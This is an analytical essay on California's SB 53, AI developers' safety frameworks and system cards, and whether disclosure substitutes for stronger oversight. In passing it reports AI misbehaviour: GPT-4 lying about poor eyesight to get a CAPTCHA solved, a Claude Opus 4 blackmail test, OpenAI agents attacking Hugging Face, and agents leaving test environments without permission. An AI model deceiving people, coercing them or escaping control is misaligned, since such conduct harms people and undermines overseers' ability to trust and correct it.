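Frameworks since January 2026 give this worry some support. OpenAI's May framework for SB 53 is less specific about safeguards than its separate policy, and Anthropic made a similar split just before the law took effect. In the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also adopted the narrower reading of its own wording.

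SaferAI had already found many vague commitments in developers' frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the vagueness. Developers have also weakened promises to pause development, but competition could explain that at least as well as fear of a $1 million penalty. Keeping separate documents may even have preserved some detailed commitments that lawyers would have removed from a single binding document. The evidence is consistent with penalties encouraging vagueness, but it is too limited to show how much they do so.

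A better test would compare what a developer promised on the same subject before and after January 2026. For each change, a reader could note whether a number, a deadline or a named safeguard was dropped or moved to another document. SB 53 makes this easier by requiring developers to justify material changes to the frameworks it requires. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules because of the July attack, and a reader could check whether any new, specific safeguards appear in its SB 53 framework or only in its voluntary policy.

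SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so the ban can still apply to a promise moved to a voluntary policy. But a developer can make a promise sincerely and still fail to keep it. The state would then have to show that the developer had misled people, which is harder than showing that it failed to follow a binding framework.

Some vagueness may also be an improvement. If OpenAI responds to Bonta's lawsuit by no longer assuring the public of constant oversight that it cannot provide, people will have less false comfort, but they will also lose a commitment they could hold the company to.

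California could reduce the incentive by setting minimum requirements for a framework, such as naming at least one safeguard that the developer will apply at each danger threshold. Companies would still choose the safeguard, but they could not satisfy the law by promising only "appropriate measures". The state could also sign agreements with developers, as Bonta did with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI can change its own framework alone, but it presumably needs the state's consent to change the agreement because the state is a party to it.

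The law could also require developers to report more facts about what has already happened, such as every time an agent leaves its test environment without permission. Officials could then check the reported number against the company's records. The law would have to define "leaves" and "without permission", because a developer that chose its own definitions could lower the number without preventing any escapes.

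## What disclosures do when few people read them

A false statement has consequences only if somebody notices it is false, and most pages of a system card have few readers. Defenders of disclosure can reply that readership is the wrong measure of its value, because a card can have at least three effects even if hardly anyone reads it. Writing it may lead a developer's staff to run a test they would otherwise have skipped. Publishing it creates a dated record of what the company knew and promised. And once most companies publish cards, a company that doesn't may look irresponsible and feel pressure to publish one too.

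Each effect could occur without the others. For example, a team might learn nothing from filling in a model card, but a prosecutor might still be able to use a statement in it.

### Whether writing a card changes the writer

Suppose a disclosure template includes a question about how well a medical model works for patients over 80, and the team has never checked. The team can run the test, write "not tested" or delete the question. They will probably run the test if it is quick and if someone who can delay the launch would object to the other two options. For a disclosure to prompt testing in this way, the question must be specific and someone with some power inside the company must read the answer, but the public doesn't have to.

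For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners who worked on documentation at technology companies and consulting firms. Many described it as tedious. A startup founder called it a "luxury", and some engineers preferred technical projects because documentation did not help them get promoted. A "forcing function" helped, such as a rule that a team must finish its documentation before a product can pass review and launch.

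A requirement can make a team write a document, but it is less clear that it makes the team run tests. One data scientist had to write new code to answer each question about a dataset, so in that case the form did lead to some analysis. Another participant found that a template had too many questions, some of them hard to answer, and shortened it. Chang and Custis list more robust models among the benefits of documentation, but the remark they quote in support is about rigorous testing before launch, which a team could do without writing a card.

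Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues studied what people think about while writing a model card in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (2024). They asked eight computer science graduate students in Brazil to imagine designing a system to score applicants for loans or university places. The students thought aloud as they filled in a model card, then answered questions about it. They raised many ethical issues but wrote down few of them. The table counts passages on some of the topics, and its counts of spoken passages include the interviews afterwards.

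| Subject | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| How much the system should decide by itself | 13 | 7 |
| The student's own values | 8 | 6 |
| Ethics of choices made during development | 22 | 4 |
| Consequences to avoid | 14 | 2 |
| People the system would affect | 9 | 0 |
| The student's responsibility for the system | 5 | 0 |

No card described a development choice that its writer considered unethical. Cards would naturally leave out some of what students said, since people talk through ideas that they later reject, but these omissions followed a pattern. One student said, "I can be a little unethical and ask for the address." His card noted that the model might link addresses to income and turn applicants down, but did not present this as an ethical problem. Another said she had removed applicants' age because using it was not fair, yet her card still listed age among the variables.

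All eight said afterwards that they had left out nothing relevant. The systems were imaginary, so fear of a lawsuit can't explain the omissions. Staff at a real developer have stronger reasons to leave things out, because the company has lawyers and must protect its reputation.

The study can't establish that the card prompted the students' reflections, because no student worked without a reflection tool and all of them had received a summary of ethical principles. Each student also designed a system with a different reflection tool, but the researchers left the comparison for later work. They concluded that a model card alone does not seem to be enough to encourage deeper reflection. Under the original proposal, developers would also complete the card after building the model, when acting on a new doubt about the design is expensive.

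A larger experiment tested how documentation affects readers. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 engineers and students a jewelry chain's plan to use face recognition in its stores to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". They received a sample of the training data, 171 photos mostly of white people and mostly of men. Eleven also got a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it.

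Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five. According to the datasheet, the photos came from a source whose users were mainly white and male, so some participants may only have repeated what they had read there.

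Boyd had prepared the datasheet and the engineers only read it, so the result can't show that writing a datasheet changes the writer. It does support another reason not to judge a datasheet by how many people read it. Even if only the engineers about to train a model on the data open it, it has reached the readers who most need it.

None of these studies examined the safety tests in a frontier developer's system card. SB 53 could have the effect defenders hope for, since a company that must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk has to carry some out first. But the law requires summaries only of the assessments a company makes under its own framework, so a company that plans few tests can report few.

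### Dated statements in later disputes

A company that has published a warning about a danger cannot easily claim later that it did not know. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for California lawmakers, repeats a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risks.

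People can expose a broken promise only if the promise was specific enough to break, somebody kept a copy, and there is evidence of what the company did. That evidence usually has to come from another source. Few promises in safety frameworks are as easy to check as xAI's numerical limit on how often a model may lie.

Officials used system cards in the California briefing, which the committee prepared for a September 11, 2025 hearing on SB 53. Two of the briefing's four examples of AI models deceiving people or resisting control in tests come from system cards. In the example from OpenAI's card for GPT-4, the model tried to hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have poor eyesight when asked whether it was a bot. The other is the blackmail test from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.

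The GPT-4 card was about two and a half years old by then, and OpenAI had since released several stronger models, so probably few people were still reading it. Yet it supplied part of the case for a law, which suggests that a card can matter long after most readers have lost interest.

The examples probably did not change the vote. The state senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0, and the same committee had approved an earlier version 10 to 0. The briefing says the behaviors occurred in research settings, but omits that Anthropic had designed its test to leave the model only two options, blackmail or acceptance. The committee used the cards as evidence of what models can do, and did not compare any company's promises with its conduct.

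Anthropic supported the bill, so it had no reason to regret supplying an example, but a company that opposed regulation might publish fewer alarming results. Two of the supposed benefits therefore conflict, because the more useful a card is as evidence against its developer, the less the developer's staff will want to write down. The Brazilian students were selective even though nobody could use their cards against them.

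### Comparing two versions of one framework

A record also lets outsiders see what a company has stopped promising. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The table shows three of the differences.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that OpenAI tracks | Cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and biological and chemical weapons |
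| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| A competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Not addressed | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on certain conditions |

The most important change is that the later version no longer lists persuasion among the tracked dangers, an omission that is easy to miss. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model whose risk was still high after safeguards in any tracked category, so a model that was dangerously good at changing people's beliefs could have been blocked for that alone. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning. Those rules may reduce the harm, but they do not make a persuasion test a condition of release.

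OpenAI attached conditions to the provision about competitors, including that it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. A critic can call the provision permission to lower standards, while OpenAI can argue that one company holding back alone does little to reduce the total risk. Both can see from the text that OpenAI's safeguards may now depend partly on what other companies do.

The comparison can't show why OpenAI made these changes. OpenAI might have learned that persuasion was less dangerous than it had thought, or that it couldn't measure the danger well, or it might have wanted to avoid a delay. The comparison also can't show whether OpenAI tested any model less thoroughly afterwards. A reader would have to check that by comparing system cards from before and after April 2025, and even those would leave out any tests that OpenAI ran but didn't publish.

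SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes, which should help readers understand why a developer made them. But the text of the law that AGORA reproduces does not require the developer to keep the earlier version online, so anyone who wants to compare versions would need to save each one when it appears.

### How a practice becomes a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about how someone in a given position should behave. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink described three stages in which norms spread among states. In the first, emergence, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt a norm. Once enough states have done so, a cascade begins, and others adopt the norm because of international pressure, even where nobody at home is demanding the change. In the last stage, internalization, people take the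 norm for granted and stop debating it.

Each stage has different motives, so each should look different among AI developers:

| Stage | Why states comply | What to look for among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Persuasion and domestic politics | A few companies publish before others expect it |
| Cascade | A wish for legitimacy, conformity and esteem | Companies publish because competitors do, and make excuses when they don't |
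| Internalization | Habit | Staff prepare a card without asking whether they should |

The early history fits a norm cascade. The Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, came only eight months after Anthropic published its first. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a cascade seldom starts before about a third of states have adopted a norm, and that it also matters which states adopt it. Several of the most important developers had signed the Seoul commitments, so by 2024 a cascade was at least plausible.

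The comparison between states and companies is limited because there are only a few frontier developers, they compete for the same customers, and a government can order them to publish. The theory also still requires an audience. adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes, comments that a state's wish for legitimacy at home seems to imply that people there want the norm after all. Similarly, a missing card can embarrass a company only if somebody notices. But noticing takes much less effort than reading 200 pages, so a norm could work if many people check for the card, even if very few read it.

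SB 53 is the strongest evidence that publishing had become an expected practice, because lawmakers based a legal duty on documents that companies had invented. In its findings, the legislature says the major developers had already established frontier AI frameworks as "an industry best practice". The law accepts a system card as the required transparency report if the card contains the necessary information. It also requires a developer's framework to explain how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices".

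But the law is also evidence that the norm was not enough, since there would have been less reason to require good model cards if developers throughout the industry had already been publishing them. In the same finding, the legislature says that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and concludes that reporting must be mandatory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adds that model cards vary so widely in detail that they can create a false impression that some models are safer than others.

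Lawmakers dropped from SB 53 a provision for independent audits starting in 2030, but kept the duty to publish. The law supports the view that repetition can turn a company's practice into a rule, but not the view that repetition leads companies to accept checks they have not chosen.

### Evidence that the norm is weak

A norm is weak if companies ignore it when it is inconvenient and lose little. In 2025, Google and xAI published model cards late, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, and fewer companies agreed to report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. None of the three developers is known to have faced consequences beyond criticism.

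But a violation does not prove that no norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking at how violators explain themselves. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognized a growing norm against them, because otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. By this test, Google and OpenAI both recognized a norm, since Google denied breaking its commitments and OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI is not known to have explained its delay, which suggests that it felt less pressure.

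These excuses did the companies very little harm. OpenAI's excuse also narrowed the norm by implying that developers owe the public reports only on their most capable models. In 2025 the two companies apparently felt enough pressure from the norm to explain themselves, but not enough to publish on time.

It is also weaker outside the leading American companies. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments but got very poor grades for their safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. If a cascade began in 2024, it had little effect on these two companies beyond getting them to sign.

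SB 53 had made some of the contents of the late 2026 cards compulsory, so their being fuller and more punctual is poor evidence of a stronger disclosure norm. The parts that no law requires, such as Anthropic's pages on model welfare and OpenAI's long chapter on monitorability, are more informative and suggest that some voluntary disclosure has become routine at the two companies. Other voluntary pages, such as those on coding ability, help sell the model and would probably exist without any norm.

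Even a strong norm of publishing frameworks might do little for oversight. Leading developers have weakened their promises to pause development while continuing to publish frameworks, so a company can follow the norm while making its framework less demanding. If outsiders reward companies for publishing and ignore the frameworks' contents, the norm may encourage transparency theater.

### What would count against each effect

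The main objection to these benefits is that a defender of disclosure can claim them whatever happens. If a developer runs a new test, the defender can say the template caused it. If nobody has used a card in court, the defender can say someone may do so in ten years. If a company makes an excuse for not publishing a card, the defender can say the excuse shows that the norm exists. Because this argument fits every outcome, it gives no reason to prefer one disclosure law to another.

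Defenders can answer this by stating beforehand what would change their minds:

| Claimed effect | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Writing leads to tests | Developers answer new required questions with "not assessed", or their records show that they had already planned every test they report |
| The record exposes false or broken statements | Investigators rely almost entirely on subpoenas and whistleblowers, or courts find published assurances too vague to enforce |
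| Repetition creates a norm | Developers that no law covers stop publishing and lose nothing, or covered developers shorten their cards as soon as a law lapses |

Some evidence of the first kind already exists, since many vendors left part of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet blank. That form isn't tied to a launch review, so the blanks are stronger evidence against voluntary questions than against mandatory ones. A regulator could set up a fairer trial by adding one specific question to a required report and asking each developer when it planned the relevant test. If developers planned most of these tests after the regulator announced the question, the question probably prompted them.

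California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test the value of the record, because the state relies partly on the company's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight. American courts often treat vague boasts as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. If the court treated these assurances as puffery, future developers would have less to fear from making similar statements. A settlement would leave the question open, but a ruling that the assurances misled people would be strong evidence of the record's value, even if only a few people had read them.

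The norm is harder to test while SB 53 is in force. If Congress overrode the state law without replacing its reporting duties, developers could cut their cards back immediately, and outsiders could see what they removed. For now, companies below the law's thresholds offer the best comparison. Their cards would be good evidence of a norm only if they included unfavorable results, since a small company also has commercial reasons to publish high scores.

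## Checking whether disclosure replaces stronger oversight

Once companies routinely publish safety documents, lawmakers may decide that publishing is enough. A developer could then avoid rules that limit what it releases or require it to admit inspectors, and even an accurate, widely read system card would leave oversight weaker than it might have been. Scholars made similar arguments about company audits, university assessments and city websites before anyone applied them to frontier AI.

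### What critics of transparency predict

In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the rapid spread of auditing in Britain, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly checked the systems managers used to monitor work rather than the work itself. Audits became rituals that reassured people, and when an audited organization failed, the usual response was to demand more audits. If the same happens with AI, developers will write procedures that are easy to audit, and auditors will confirm that staff followed them without learning whether the model is dangerous. California's new definition of an AI audit fits this prediction because it covers a company's controls and processes. METR's autumn work at Anthropic is a counterexample, since METR used internal data to make its own estimate of how fast the models were improving.

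In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), an essay on official assessments of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern asked what visibility conceals. Good teaching depends partly on trust and experience, which performance indicators leave out. When a department's reputation depends on the indicators, its staff work to improve them, and outsiders may mistake them for a full measure of its teaching. An AI developer's disclosures might similarly leave out whether a safety researcher who objects to a launch can delay it. Strathern's argument implies that model cards will grow longer while launch decisions stay as obscure as before. The cards have grown longer since 2024, but outsiders know too little about launch decisions to check the second part of that prediction.

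Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. One is that seeing a system does not give anyone the power to change it. Data brokers, for example, have survived years of exposure because publicity does them little harm. If bad practices continue after exposure, people may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also object to the idea of looking inside an algorithm, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. They would expect even a complete account of a model to give outsiders little control over its developer. They do not conclude that secrecy is better, but they think anyone who finds that shame doesn't work should ask who has the power to act.

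In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021), the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute examined initiatives at IBM, Google and Facebook and argued that technology companies promote transparency because it draws attention away from their power and from what the law should require of them. Zalnieriute's *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* extends the criticism to governments. If the criticism of companies is right, they should support laws that require disclosure and fight laws that restrict what they do. OpenAI's record mostly fits. It opposed California's strict 2024 bill, and after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state for more incident reporting. But a company could also prefer disclosure because it believes that nobody knows enough yet to write good restrictions.

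In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of algorithms the cities used, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers for helping to make AI a normal public utility. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied that making AI seem normal was the danger. The two registers had eight entries in total, on subjects such as chatbots, parking checks and the sorting of complaints. Listing was optional, and neither register covered welfare or policing, where algorithms had done some of the worst harm. Amsterdam had also removed two entries in 2021, for unclear reasons. Cath and Jansen called the result "ethics theater" because harmless examples made it easier to avoid asking whether cities should use AI at all. The Dutch government had revealed very little about its system for detecting welfare fraud, and activists had to sue to defeat it.

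Applied to AI developers, Cath and Jansen's argument predicts that companies will disclose harmless uses and omit sensitive ones. This prediction is wrong about system cards, which have included blackmail tests and security failures, but it may be right about models that developers use internally. Cath and Jansen wrote within a year of the registers' launch, too early to know whether cities would add the sensitive systems later. They still considered the registers a laudable first step.

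### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Whether a disclosure law displaced something better is hard to test, because nobody can observe the rules that would have existed without it. Researchers can more easily check whether the law delayed stronger rules or prepared for them. If politicians used the law as a reason to reject or weaken a stricter bill, that would be evidence of delay. Evidence of preparation would be a later, stricter law that relied on information or duties the disclosure law had created.

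California is the best place to look because its legislature passed the stricter bill first. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers write and implement safety protocols before training a model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

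Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of what California should do instead. In June 2025 the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which independent parties would check what companies published. SB 53 later drew on this approach. The report also recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It endorsed no bill, but it argued that "transparency alone is insufficient" (quoted by ARI), citing the tobacco industry's success in misleading the public.

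In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a narrower bill, into a disclosure bill. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the change as an application of the expert report. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls it a "watered-down bill" designed to avoid "spooking industry critics". Legislators weakened it further in the final negotiations, cutting the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

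The table compares SB 1047 with what California has enacted. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the change in liability. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that the 2026 laws still do not require a kill switch.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Audit laws signed in 2026 |
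|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Must be reasonable | Developer chooses them, then must follow its own framework | No change |
| Independent audits | Required every year | Not required | Rules for auditors, but audits stay voluntary |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Liability for harm by a model | Yes | No new liability | No new liability |

SB 53 therefore adopted most of what the expert report recommended on disclosure, but much less of what it recommended on verifying those disclosures. Two years after the veto, California has not enacted any of the four requirements in the SB 1047 column.

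Wiener's public position changed during 2026. In February, while the Trump administration was discouraging state regulation, he said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, and by September Wiener was telling Mission Local that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake. He was criticizing Newsom's decision, not SB 53, his own later bill.

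### The case for calling SB 53 a substitute

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state spent a year on a study and a lighter bill while AI models became much more capable. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. When lawmakers and safety advocates criticized the veto in 2026, Newsom's office defended it by pointing out that he had signed SB 53, a disclosure law less strict than the bill he had rejected.

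The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests what California lost. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the attack with OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behavior weeks earlier. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. An auditor with legal powers might have insisted on examining both. Still, SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, since an annual audit could easily have missed it. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the incident, but no official or court has had to decide whether it would.

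The evidence of substitution is stronger in New York. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that, according to ARI, required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, which gave her a respectable precedent for a lighter law. She might have weakened the bill without that precedent, since the industry wanted changes, but the example suggests that one state's disclosure law can lead another to weaken a stricter bill.

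### The case for calling it a step

The realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. SB 53 also could not have caused the veto, which came a year earlier. Newsom's office argues that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and California went on to regulate auditors in 2026.

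Ziosi and coauthors call SB 53 "a critical first step" and write that it should not be the final chapter. But they are partly defending their own design. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both their report and the California expert report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report, contributed to theirs.

Most of the stricter measures were under way before SB 53 could produce any evidence, which weakens their case. Illinois, which now requires annual audits, was already considering a bill that included audits when Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025. California's auditor registry also began as a 2025 bill. The version analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* required auditors to enroll from January 2027, two years earlier than under the law Newsom signed. It covered only audits that another state law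 required, so its drafters were evidently preparing for mandatory audits that California still doesn't have.

SB 53's disclosures do not seem to have prompted these measures. The event that most strengthened the demand for oversight was an attack that the law did not require anyone to report. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence, so it should at least have shown whether developers were complying with it. But in August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

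On balance, the veto delayed stronger rules in California, and SB 53 made that delay easier to defend but did not stop further bills. SB 53 may plausibly have helped bring about the audit laws, but there is little evidence for this so far. The case would be much stronger if legislators used the state's confidential risk summaries or its first annual incident report, due in 2027, to justify a specific new requirement.

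### How disclosures enter the lobbying

A developer could try to use its system cards to argue that it needs no regulation. Its voluntary documents can also influence the law less directly, by giving legislators a starting point. In his July 2025 announcement, Wiener described SB 53 as codifying commitments that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, which made the bill harder for them to oppose.

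Disclosures also helped supporters of regulation. The same announcement quotes the expert report's finding that companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". A company that publishes an alarming result therefore gives lawmakers a reason to act, although they can also copy a lenient rule from its safety framework.

The stakes are higher in Congress, because a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. ARI considers SB 53 a good first step but a poor federal standard. SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use. It also sets no minimum for safety frameworks, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. California can correct such gaps fairly quickly, but Congress can take years to amend a law even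 when most members agree, so a federal version of SB 53 that preempted state laws could block stronger state rules in the meantime.

A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the affected laws included AB 2013, California's law on training data. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI called the proposal the best federal framework yet, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The draft's sponsors introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to meet standards and obtain licenses.

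### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It went further than SB 53 by requiring independent evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

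Under the draft bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it available.

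Hashim (2026) lists further objections to the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act deals with less well.

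Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that lawmakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft is never a company's ideal law, but argues that it still anchors the negotiations.

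A reasonable argument for the court's role is that an official who can block a model alone could use that power to punish a company the administration dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill with its own treatment by the government in mind. That risk justifies an independent judge, but not telling the judge to consider only one side's harm or leaving the Commerce Department unable to set standards for evaluators.

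Companies also want one national rule because different state laws are expensive to follow. Congress could address that concern with a strong federal law, or by overriding state laws only for a limited time, as in the June draft. If the override is permanent and the federal rules are weak, no state can go further, and disclosure and self-certified evaluation replace stronger oversight.

Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, will take part in this debate. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he supports a strong federal regulator, audits and a kill switch, and opposes broad preemption. His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group with substantial funding from Anthropic. When his opponents criticized this, Wiener replied that the group backed him because of his record on AI laws. His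 stance on preemption differs from Anthropic's draft, which is some evidence that the money has not bought his agreement.

### Whether publishing earns trust regardless of content

Disclosure could also weaken oversight by reassuring people. If voters trust a developer more because it publishes a 200-page card, whatever the card contains, they may see less need for audits. In *The pseudo-panopticon*, a paper on corporate social responsibility, Coombs and Holladay (2013) similarly argue that companies' claims of openness create an impression of full disclosure, which leads people to believe that someone is watching and that companies must therefore behave. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment.

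No published experiment seems to have tested whether system cards have this effect. Ananny and Crawford found little good evidence even for the general belief that transparency builds trust, and noted that whether it does depends on who is reading and how clear and relevant they find the information. The trial that added model cards on Hugging Face measured downloads. It had no group with an empty or badly argued card, so it can't separate the effect of having a card from the effect of its contents. Disclosure can also reduce trust, as Anthropic found when it disclosed that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

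The question matters for judging laws because lawmakers often count public trust as a benefit. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. They suggest that good policy can "assuage the concerns of those most worried about the risks". If a state judged its law by whether worry fell, it would count a reassuring but empty card as a success.

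An experiment could test this cheaply. Researchers would describe the same AI company to three randomly chosen groups. One group would get no system card, another would get a long card with weak evidence of safety, and the last would get a card of the same length with strong evidence. Everyone would then rate their trust in the company from 0 to 100 and say whether the law should require independent audits. Two differences matter:

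effect of publishing anything = trust with the weak card − trust with no card

effect of better evidence = trust with the strong card − trust with the weak card

Suppose average trust was 40 with no card, 55 with the weak card and 58 with the strong one. The company would gain 15 points by publishing even the weak card and only 3 more by having good evidence. If support for mandatory audits also fell among people who saw the weak card, that would be direct evidence that disclosure can reduce the demand for oversight. The researchers should repeat the test with legislative staff, who have more influence over whether an audit bill passes.
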